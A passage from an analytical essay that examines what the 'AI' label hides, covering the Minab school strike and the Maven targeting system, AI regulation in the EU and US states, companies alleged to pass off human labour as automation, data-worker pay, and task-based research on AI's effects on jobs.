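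Software was nevertheless involved. The Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how a commander can pick a target on the screen, receive suggestions about which unit and weapon to use, and order the strike in the same program. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, because military records still described it as a Guard facility. Put together, these reports suggest the following division of labour:

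| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what the building was | Stored the entry | Classed it as a naval facility and did not correct the entry |
| Gathering information | Maven combined the data; Claude scanned and summarised documents | Had left the analyst's tool unconnected to the target database |
| Proposing targets | Maven recommended the site | Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much |
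| Checking the target | Image comparison was available for doubtful sites | Reviewed targets beforehand; it is unclear whether they used the optional vetting process |
| Approving the strike | No reported role | Commanders decide under US doctrine |

Reports differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, suggesting a site from a faulty record is different from mistaking a school for a base.

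American officials told the *Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The later reports complicate this but don't refute it, since Maven may have accurately passed on a false record. They also describe decisions made by people. *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, in Pearls and Irritations, relays CNN reporting in which two sources said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated targets out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon office concerned, told the Associated Press that cuts had also stopped its updates to the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places.

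The summary of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, fewer staff working on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as reported causes. The headline mentions only the last, which shows how the AI label can hide other causes.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. According to Egypt Independent, investigators gave their results in April to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. In late June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, confirmed on 26 November that the results were still secret. All public accounts of the inquiry therefore rest on leaks. The only official body to report publicly, a United Nations fact-finding mission, concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe that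 the United States had committed a war crime. The mission's findings also covered a second strike, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

The death toll is uncertain too. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead and 123 children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian authorities say 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. Airwars' count of 157 has the firmest basis because it rests on individual names, but it is a minimum. Amnesty also quotes an early Iranian statement that "at least 110" schoolchildren died, though the statement's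 own breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

The law of war, like the law on hiring, applies whatever tools people use. Human Rights Watch (2026) rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake", because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Those precautions would seem to include checking a site that had not been properly reviewed for years.

### What blaming people can miss

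*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that people and software together produced the result at Minab. Maven speeds up the work and multiplies the number of decisions. It also presents information from many sources on one clean screen, so an old entry looks as reliable as a new one. People tend to defer to such a system, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and approve output they are supposed to question. "Humans, not AI" is a better summary of Minab than "the AI did it", but it leaves out the software's part.

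Reviewers can face heavy time pressure. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Checking each one for half an hour would take more than 500 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for at least 63 people. An army that buys software to produce the list in minutes, but does not pay for those reviewers, has decided in advance that most targets will get less checking. A reviewer who then misses a school is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

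Speed could explain why nobody caught the Minab mistake in the final days, but not why the mistake was there. Albergotti's sources thought the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose long before a war, which would have given analysts years to correct the entry. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said the agency's rules required analysts to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but its leaders tolerated much slower work.

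The system's design was also at fault. A program could have checked each target against public maps and flagged anything that looked like a school. Some targeting experts now want this safeguard, according to the Decoder. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that "Militaries rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools" and so don't get them. Responsibility for this lies with the Pentagon as the buyer, and perhaps with Palantir as the maker, rather than with whoever was on duty that morning.

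The objection therefore counts strongly against blaming the nearest person, but much less against looking for responsible people at all. Bender's sixth question allows an organisation as an answer, and her second, about who is automating a task and why, leads to the buyers and designers. Woodcock and Dorsey's remaining worry is harder to answer. When several programs filter information before anyone sees it, investigators may be unable to establish what a commander knew, and legal responsibility often depends on that. A log of what each reviewer saw, for how long, and what they changed would help if the army kept it and let investigators read it.

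### Two ways to write the law

Lawmakers writing new rules can define AI and attach duties to some of its uses, or they can name a task, such as deciding who gets a loan, and regulate any software that does it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system, in Article 3, as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act bans some uses, such as inferring workers' emotions in most circumstances, and lists others as high-risk, including software that filters job applications, grades students or assesses creditworthiness. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them and make human oversight possible. The Act sets separate duties for chatbots and general-purpose models, so a product that fits no listed use may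 still be regulated.

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Some of the most harmful automation has been of that kind. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$500 in each fortnight of unemployment. The government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of people before conceding in 2019 that the method was unlawful. A similar scheme in Europe would probably fall outside the Act because its calculation is only a division. The algorithm used to grade A-levels in England in 2020 might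 fall outside it for a similar reason, although the Act lists grading students as a high-risk use.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Maven would be outside it whatever the definition. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those for listed uses, including hiring, until December 2027.

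California's privacy regulator took the second approach in rules approved in September 2025. The rules cover any technology, even a simple formula, that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. From January 2027, businesses that use technology this way must tell people beforehand, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

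A business is exempt from these duties if a human reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Having someone click "approve" isn't enough. But when a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, she makes a real decision about those applicants and nobody makes one about the rest. It isn't clear whether her firm is exempt.

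California's Civil Rights Council regulations on hiring, in force since October 2025, cover a computational process that merely "facilitates" a human decision, such as one that ranks applicants. The EU's 2016 data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and lenders used to argue that a credit score from another company was only advice. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

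Rules that name the task, however, cover only the tasks their drafters thought of. A rule about decisions does not cover an invented sentence in a medical note or a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl. Williams and Winters accept this and propose separate laws for separate harms, such as criminal penalties for intimate deepfakes, compulsory testing of decision systems for accuracy and bias, and a ban on chatbots conducting therapy. They compare regulating all AI alike to putting the same rules on children's bicycles and airliners because both are vehicles. Their approach is easier to debate, since a legislator can tell what a bill on chatbot therapy would do, but it requires many bills, and each will probably come after the harm.

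Colorado's AI Act of 2024 resembled the European one, with a definition of AI and a list of consequential decisions. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law on "automated decision-making technology" that takes effect in January 2027. The new law requires companies to tell people when software influenced a decision, and to provide an explanation and human review when the decision goes against them. It drops the earlier requirements that companies take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and assess their systems' impact. The new law's wording is closer to what Bender and Hanna recommend, but its obligations on companies are lighter.

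## How much of the work sold as automatic is done by people?

Some companies claim to have automated a task while people still do it out of sight. The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor named this "fauxtomation" in her 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*. She had overheard a man in a café marvelling that an app knew his lunch would be ready twenty minutes early. The woman behind the counter told him that she had sent the message herself.

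Hidden labour of this kind can take different forms, and they don't all mean that the product is a sham. Suppose a restaurant buys software that takes orders at its drive-through window. People may be working on it in three places:

- Before the sale, workers listen to recordings of customers and type out what they said. The developers train the model on these transcripts. Making and labelling training data in this way is called data work.
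- While the software is running, workers check the orders that it is least sure of and correct mistakes.
- Workers enter the orders themselves, while the customers or the company's investors believe that a machine does it.

Imagining a strike helps to tell these cases apart. If the transcribers stopped work, the drive-through would carry on as before, but the model would not learn the names of new burgers. If the checkers stopped, more customers would get the wrong food, and if the people who enter the orders stopped, nobody would get any food.

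### Nate's shopping app

Nate was a New York start-up with a shopping app. When a user pressed "buy" on a pair of trainers on a retailer's website, the app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, brought a civil suit against the founder, Albert Saniger. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI did all this. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time, summarised in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so the account below consists of allegations.

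In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. He answered that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. At the time, contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing virtually every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a second round worth about $34 million, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn the company began using bots, which can only shop on websites they have been prepared for. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crashed every time a shop added a new product.

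The fund's employee had asked a question very close to Bender's "What is being automated?" and had bought something through the app, but neither revealed the contractors. A test purchase can't show whether software or a person placed the order, because the shoes arrive either way. The SEC also says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of "VIP" investors whose orders staff should complete promptly.

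Records would have been better evidence. Nate had an internal dashboard that showed its automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and told people the data was a trade secret. The company's bills for contractors would have been nearly as informative. If a worker needs five minutes to place an order, 1,000 orders a day take 83 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. A fund that knew Nate was paying hundreds of people in a call centre could have asked what work they did.

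### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Between October 2022 and May 2023 it told investors in official filings that the system eliminated human order taking. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), which Presto accepted without admitting or denying the findings, software and people divided the work like this in the versions that Presto built itself:

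| Step | Original version, from September 2022 | Pilot version, from June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the customer's speech into text | Software | Software |
| Entering the order | A person, for every order | A person, for about 70% of orders |
| Turning the confirmation into speech | Software | Software |

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. This was the share of orders that the restaurant's staff did not have to touch, including orders entered by agents Presto had hired, mostly in the Philippines and India. In December 2023, after the SEC had begun to investigate, Presto put the rate at 85% on average and disclosed that agents worked on every order at most of the restaurants. The automation rate at those restaurants was therefore high if only the staff's work counts, but zero if the agents' work is included.

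The 85% figure is still useful to a restaurant manager who wants to free an employee from the headset, since it makes little difference to her kitchen who typed "large fries". But it would mislead investors, who were paying for a business that could grow cheaply, because wages rise with the number of orders, while the computing for an extra order costs almost nothing. One Presto executive worried in January 2023 that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was also an exaggeration, because software did the transcription.

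Presto supplied its largest customer with technology from another company, Hi Auto. The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help Hi Auto's system needed, and so had no adequate basis for saying that those units eliminated human order taking.

### Just Walk Out

At stores with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, cameras and sensors track what customers pick up, and Amazon sends them a receipt after they leave. When the company announced in April 2024 that it was removing the system from 30 of its US grocery stores, many news articles said the stores had depended on more than 1,000 workers in India watching video. The articles relied on an earlier report that people had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022.

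According to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon called the reports "erroneous" and said that its staff label data to improve the system. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, got a fuller account from Dilip Kumar, one of the executives who invented it. According to Kumar, staff label video of shoppers so that the algorithms can learn from it. They labelled a significant portion of the early sales in large stores, but only after the sales had taken place. They also check some sales before the receipt goes out. The software estimates how confident it is that a particular shopper took a particular product, and a person may verify the match if that confidence is below a certain level. Kumar said this affects "a small portion" of receipts, but would not give a percentage. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high even with the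 labelled sales included.

Both accounts could be partly right. Suppose that out of 1,000 sales, staff labelled 680 the following week and checked 20 before sending the receipt. People would have reviewed 700 sales, but the software would have billed 980 customers on its own. The labelling was training work, and only the 20 checks were part of the billing. Bender's encyclopedia article describes the payment system as "being handled by workers in India", which is more than the public evidence supports, but Amazon is asking people to trust a figure that it won't publish.

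Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but says other businesses use Just Walk Out at over 360 locations in five countries. This expansion would be expensive if people had to check most sales, so it suggests, but only indirectly, that they don't.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Bender's article also lists driverless cars in the US that workers in Mexico operate remotely when needed. The car companies distinguish between remote driving, in which a person steers from a distance, and remote assistance, in which a person answers a question from the car's software. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

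Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, says its staff might tell a car which lane is open, but the software remains in control and can reject the advice. Its safety chief told a Senate committee in February 2026 that some of these workers are in the Philippines. Waymo then told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 of the staff who advise the cars were on duty at any time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars.

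These are the companies' own descriptions, but the staff numbers support their main point. Seventy people can't drive thousands of cars, so the software must be doing nearly all the driving. The workers still matter, though. In December 2025, San Francisco had something close to the imaginary strike for a few hours when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood still and added to the congestion.

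### What the AI label leaves out

A seller can truthfully call a product "AI-powered" if any part of it uses machine learning. Presto's speech recognition used machine learning, so the label was accurate even though people entered every order. Looking at each step separately shows that Presto had automated the transcription and the read-back, but not the order entry, which was the step its investors cared about.

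The sixth type in Bender's testimony, access to human labour through services such as Uber and Mechanical Turk, would also have helped here, although the book dropped it. Both services are open about using people. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence" and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside. If the allegations are true, Nate belonged to the same type but was presented as automation, when in fact people made the purchases after users pressed a button. A buyer who knows this type has a name for what a product might be if it isn't automation.

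Using the word "automation" instead of "AI" would not have stopped either company's deception. Saniger made his claims about "automation" as well as AI, and Presto had the word in its name and reported an "automated order completion" rate. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out that such deception did not begin with AI. The blood-testing company Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines, and the truck maker Nikola filmed a prototype that seemed to drive but was rolling down a slope.

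Lawyers call false or exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing", which means overstating a product's environmental benefits. The SEC's first such cases, in March 2024, ended with penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 for two investment advisers who had advertised AI abilities they did not have. Shareholders also filed seven class actions related to AI in 2023, fifteen in 2024 and sixteen in 2025. Saniger's case may become the first AI-washing case to reach trial, which would test how loosely a company can use the term "AI" before it commits fraud.

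### What data workers earn

Most users never hear of the people who label training data, though these people are rarely part of a fraud. Bender cites a 2020 estimate by the research firm Cognilytica that data work takes about 80% of the effort of creating a machine-learning product. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it predates ChatGPT. Some of the labelling is unpaid. When a website asks visitors to prove they are human by copying distorted letters or picking out certain pictures, their answers can become training data. Google has used such tests to improve software that reads scanned text and software that recognises images for driverless cars.

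Bender describes paid data work as precarious and extremely badly paid, with frequent wage theft. Her testimony to Congress cited 2023 reporting by *Time*, which found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Pay is higher in the United States but still modest. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by the trade union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour for an average of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. A union's survey may attract workers with grievances, so these figures may not be typical of the industry.

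A better-paid kind of data work has grown quickly. As chatbots improved, untrained raters could no longer spot mistakes in a legal argument or a diagnosis, so AI companies began to pay lawyers, doctors, physicists and programmers to write examples and grade answers. Mercor, a start-up that recruits them, was valued at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October, when its revenue was running at about $500 million a year. In October it said that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average, and that it was paying over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 people. By those figures, the average expert received about $50 a day, the pay for 35 minutes of work, so few of them can be making a living from it. In November 2025 Mercor reportedly ended a project with some 5,000 contractors and offered some of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21.

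### Is AI "always people"?

People wrote the training text, labelled the pictures and rated the answers used to build AI products, and companies that credit the results to a machine's intelligence make it easier to underpay them. Bender and Hanna write in their book that "AI is always people," which is true in this sense but misleading as a claim about how the products work. A machine that people designed and assembled can still do its task automatically, as a dishwasher does.

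Suppose a company pays people to transcribe 10,000 hours of recordings, at four hours of typing for each hour of speech, and trains a transcription program on the result. If customers then use the program on a million hours of recordings, 40,000 hours of typing have replaced the four million that people would have needed to transcribe them. The typists deserve decent pay, and the program has automated transcription. Training data doesn't always come from people, either. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 by playing against itself, with no record of human games.

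Bender's article groups raters, remote car staff and people "flat-out running" supposedly automatic systems together as hidden labour. That makes sense for questions of credit and pay, since all of these workers can be underpaid and ignored. But a buyer needs to distinguish between them, because only the last group's work means that the task has not been automated.

Cases where people check the output are difficult to classify, because checking can gradually become doing the task. A company may honestly begin with people doing most of the work and hand it over as the software improves. Presto's pilot version, for example, came to need agents for 70% of orders instead of all of them. But a company can also use the phrase "humans in the loop" to hide how much of the work people do. After a news article questioned Nate's technology in June 2022, Saniger allegedly claimed that people completed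 purchases only in certain "edge cases".

A more informative measure than either phrase is the share of human working time that the software saves. Suppose that entering 100 drive-through orders by hand takes 100 minutes, and that software now completes 30 of them alone. The agents still spend 70 minutes on the rest. If they also spend ten seconds checking each of the 30, that adds five minutes, so the system saves 25% of the work. If each check took 50 seconds, the saving would fall to 5%, even though the software completed just as many orders. Translators who correct machine output for lower pay describe a similar problem when they complain that the work is not correspondingly easier.

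## What does looking at tasks show about jobs?

Software that saves 25% of the work in a job does not usually remove 25% of the jobs. The employer may use the time to serve more customers, give staff other duties or pay for fewer hours. Labour economists have studied these choices for more than twenty years, and they start by listing the tasks that a machine takes over, as Bender and Hanna recommend. Yet Bender and Hanna dismiss some of the best-known research of this kind as nonsense.

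### Routine and nonroutine work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, developed the approach that most later studies follow, which is to treat work as a series of tasks and ask which of them a computer could perform. (A skill, by contrast, is an ability the worker brings to a task, as Autor and Price (2013) explain in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*.) They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, as with watching the temperature on a steel line, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down, as with persuading a client. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones. For example, a lawyer argues better after a quick and thorough search of past cases.

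Their model puts this in one formula:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer power, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. Because the formula adds C to L_R, computers can replace routine workers but not nonroutine ones. With β = 0.5 and 100 units of nonroutine labour, output doubles from 100 to 200 if cheap computers raise total routine work (L_R + C) from 100 units to 400. An extra unit of nonroutine labour then adds 1 unit of output instead of 0.5, and an extra unit of routine labour adds 0.25 instead of 0.5. Pay should therefore rise for nonroutine work and fall for routine work.

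To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched official US descriptions of what each occupation involves with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, Americans' work shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks, most of all in industries that were adopting computers quickly. They estimated that this shift explained 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, so a job title, like the label "AI", can hide a change in tasks.

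The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has moved since 2003, when Autor and colleagues included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque among their examples of nonroutine tasks. Machines now do both. Autor and colleagues assumed that a programmer must write the rules, and they mentioned software that learns from examples only in a footnote, as something that had played little part so far. Machine learning needs no written rules, so later researchers have had to judge directly whether it can do each task.

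### From saved hours to lost jobs

Suppose an insurance clerk works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30%, writing letters. A tool that wrote the letters instantly and perfectly would leave 28 hours of work. If she filled the free time with more of the same work, her output would rise by a factor of 40/28, or about 1.43. No letter-writing tool could raise it further unless the company changed the rest of the job.

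Real tools take some time to use, and somebody has to check the result. If the tool makes the letters k times as fast, s is the share of the job that letters take up, and c is the checking time as a share of the old week, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k + c)

| Case | Hours for the old week's work | Output per clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 1.00 |
| Letters take no time | 28 | 1.43 |
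| Letters take half the time | 34 | 1.18 |
| Half the time, plus two hours of checking | 36 | 1.11 |

The tool in the last row doubles the speed of letter writing, but each clerk gets only 11% more work done overall.

Whether it then employs fewer clerks depends on what else happens. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate the effects of automation on the demand for workers. Applied to a company with 100 such clerks and the tool in the last row, they work as follows:

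- Displacement: the software takes over part of the work, so 90 clerks can do what 100 did.
- Productivity: lower costs allow lower prices. If customers buy 10% more insurance, the company needs 99 clerks.
- New tasks: the company hires three people to deal with letters that went wrong, which brings the total to 102.

If customers buy no more than before, the total is 93. The same tasks are automated in both cases, so a list of those tasks is not enough to predict the number of jobs.

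Both outcomes occurred at American banks. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped cut the staff of an average city branch from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run and banks increased the number in cities by 43%, so the number of city tellers fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Later, customers began to bank by phone, which removed much of the reason for having a branch, and US teller jobs fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2023.

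Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. They worry particularly about "so-so technologies", which are just cheap enough for employers to adopt but save too little to lower prices much. These displace workers and create hardly any new demand. This is close to Bender and Hanna's view that people can lose their jobs to software that doesn't do those jobs well.

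### Scoring jobs for exposure

Exposure, in this research, is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could speed up or perform. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the best-known scores for large language models. (The title plays on two meanings of the abbreviation, "generative pre-trained transformer" and "general-purpose technology".) They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations, and sorted each task into one of these groups:

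- E0: a language model would not halve the time the task takes, or would make the result worse.
- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time at the same quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not, but software that somebody might build around the model could.

Their main score for an occupation is E1 + 0.5 × E2. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, with two in E1, four in E2 and four in E0, its score is 20% plus half of 40%, or 40%. The score would be 20% if E2 did not count and 60% if it counted in full. In the actual scores, tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation count double.

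By the main score, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These estimates depend heavily on software that did not yet exist. In the 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, 1.8% of jobs had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone, and just over 46% did when such software was included. These figures are not forecasts of job losses, because a task counts as exposed whether the model helps the worker or replaces her.

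Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks themselves, along with contractors who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The researchers also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rate all the tasks using slightly reworded instructions.

### What Bender and Hanna object to

In the podcast episode *An LLM Says LLMs Can Do Your Job*, Bender and Hanna (2024) went through the paper almost line by line. Bender said that GPT-4 has no information about how long a nurse or an accountant takes to do a task, so its ratings are made-up data that the researchers then turned into percentages. Hanna objected that the human raters had ties to OpenAI and did not do the jobs in question, and said she would love to see a study that asked workers. They also criticized the 50% threshold, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". Bender added that some work can't be sped up, such as teaching, where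 getting through the school day in half the time would mean teaching the children less.

Readers can check Bender's complaint about the statistics. On whether a chatbot alone would halve the time a task takes, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed for 80.8% of tasks. But each side said yes to only about one task in seven, so two raters answering at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.23, which is poor. On the broader question of whether a model could halve the time with or without extra software, agreement was 82.1%, but chance would give only about 50%, and kappa is about 0.64. So Bender is right about the narrower question, but the ratings on the broader one are fairly consistent. Those ratings could still be wrong, and the paper does not report how often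 the human raters agreed with one another.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their raters came from too few occupations, that GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the instructions, and that barbers had surprisingly high exposure because the scores took little account of how important each task is. The objection about the school day is weaker, because a task counts as exposed only if the quality stays the same, so a careful rater would put classroom teaching in E0.

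The best argument for the scores is that they are informative. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, several teams have matched exposure scores with employment records to see whether jobs developed differently. One team, led by Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford, sorted occupations by GPT-4's ratings from this paper and found that young people's employment had fallen behind in those with high scores. Meaningless numbers would not have separated the occupations like this. Bender's phrase "fabricated data" is too harsh for a rough measure that picks out jobs where young people's employment has fallen behind, although the pattern doesn't prove that AI was the cause or that any single rating is right.

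### Can an employer take a task out of a job?

Estimates of how many jobs are at risk from automation can depend more on how researchers combine tasks into jobs than on how they rate the tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne judged whole occupations and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk from computers. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used what individual workers reported doing in their jobs and estimated 9%. People with the same job title do different things, and most of them do something that is hard to automate.

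In October 2025 the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders published a report saying that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. They had asked an OpenAI model to rate 15,638 tasks, converted the ratings into a percentage for each occupation, and multiplied that percentage by the number of people employed in it. By this method, 89% of fast-food and counter workers, or 3.3 million people, would lose their jobs. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *You Talked to Workers for This Labor Research... Right?*, objected to the multiplication. Bender pointed out that the share of tasks software can do is a poor guide to job losses when an employer needs a responsible person on the spot. For example, if software takes payment for 89% of the sales at a petrol station with one cashier on the night shift, the owner must still either keep the cashier, because somebody has to accept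 deliveries and call an ambulance, or close the counter.

Bender's more basic objection is to treating jobs as bundles of tasks at all. O*NET lists cashing cheques for casino customers as a task, but the description does not mention that the person behind the counter is probably also watching for trouble. In *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an interview by the journalist Sarah Jaffe, Bender described how people come to mistake a job for the documents it produces. A program can draft a doctor's letter to a patient in seconds, but a doctor who writes it herself may realise that one of the test results doesn't fit the diagnosis.

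Eloundou and colleagues had the same doubt, writing that the list may leave out skills people need to do a job well, and that if tasks are a poor description of work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". The disagreement is about how often such losses happen. An economist can treat them as a cost that an employer will eventually notice, for example when patients get the wrong treatment. Bender and Hanna expect employers to cut the task anyway, because the savings show up in this year's accounts and the damage may fall on somebody else.

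They also differ over who makes the choice. In the 2003 model, falling computer prices drive the change, and workers move to whichever tasks suit them best. Bender and Hanna see a struggle over power. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly because they feared that studios would generate scripts by machine and then pay writers only the rewrite fee, which is much lower than the fee for an original script. The agreement that ended the strike says that AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a writer who works from it does not lose pay or credit, and that studios can't force writers to use AI. It changed the writers' position, though the task and the software stayed the same. Some economists would agree with Bender and Hanna here. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that whether machines help workers or replace them depends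 on who has power.

### Translators who correct machines

Bender and Hanna write in *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job* that AI "is not going to take your job" but will make it "a lot worse". Hanna told the science site Cosmic Log (2025) that the tools seldom replace all of a person's work, but that employers imagine they do, lay people off, and then rehire them as gig workers or pass the work to someone else in the supply chain. According to a review on ZNetwork, the book's cases of degraded work range from Amazon's warehouses to clinics, newsrooms and the film industry. The historian Jason Resnikoff found a similar pattern in the factories of the 1950s.

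Translation is a good test because Eloundou and colleagues score interpreters among the most exposed occupations, according to Knowledge at Wharton. On their podcast in January 2024, Bender and Hanna read out a post in which the artist Reid Southen said that the language-learning company Duolingo had laid off "a huge percentage" of its contract translators and that those who remained were only reviewing AI translations. Duolingo said it had parted with about 10% of its contractors, partly because of AI.

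Translators call the remaining task post-editing. They check a machine's translation against the original and correct it. Suppose a translator used to charge 12 cents a word and translate 500 words an hour, which earned her $60. An agency now offers her 6 cents a word for post-editing because it expects the work to take half the time. To earn the same, she has to get through 1,000 words an hour. If she compares every sentence with the original, she may manage only 700, which earns her $42. If she skims, she keeps her income but misses mistakes that read well in the translation. The rate rewards skimming, but the agency will probably blame her for the mistakes.

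The evidence suggests that this is common, but also that some of the work has gone. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. This survey, like the union's survey of data workers, may overstate the problem. *Lost in Translation* (2025), by Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, uses employment data instead. It finds that translator employment grew more slowly in parts of the US where more people used Google Translate, and estimates that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. "Worse, not gone" is therefore too optimistic for translators, because the work has got worse for some and others never got a job.

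The Swedish payments company Klarna comes closer to Hanna's description. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, for remote work that he compared to Uber. The assistant still kept most of the chats, so Klarna had automated a large part of the task but misjudged the rest.

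### What employment data show

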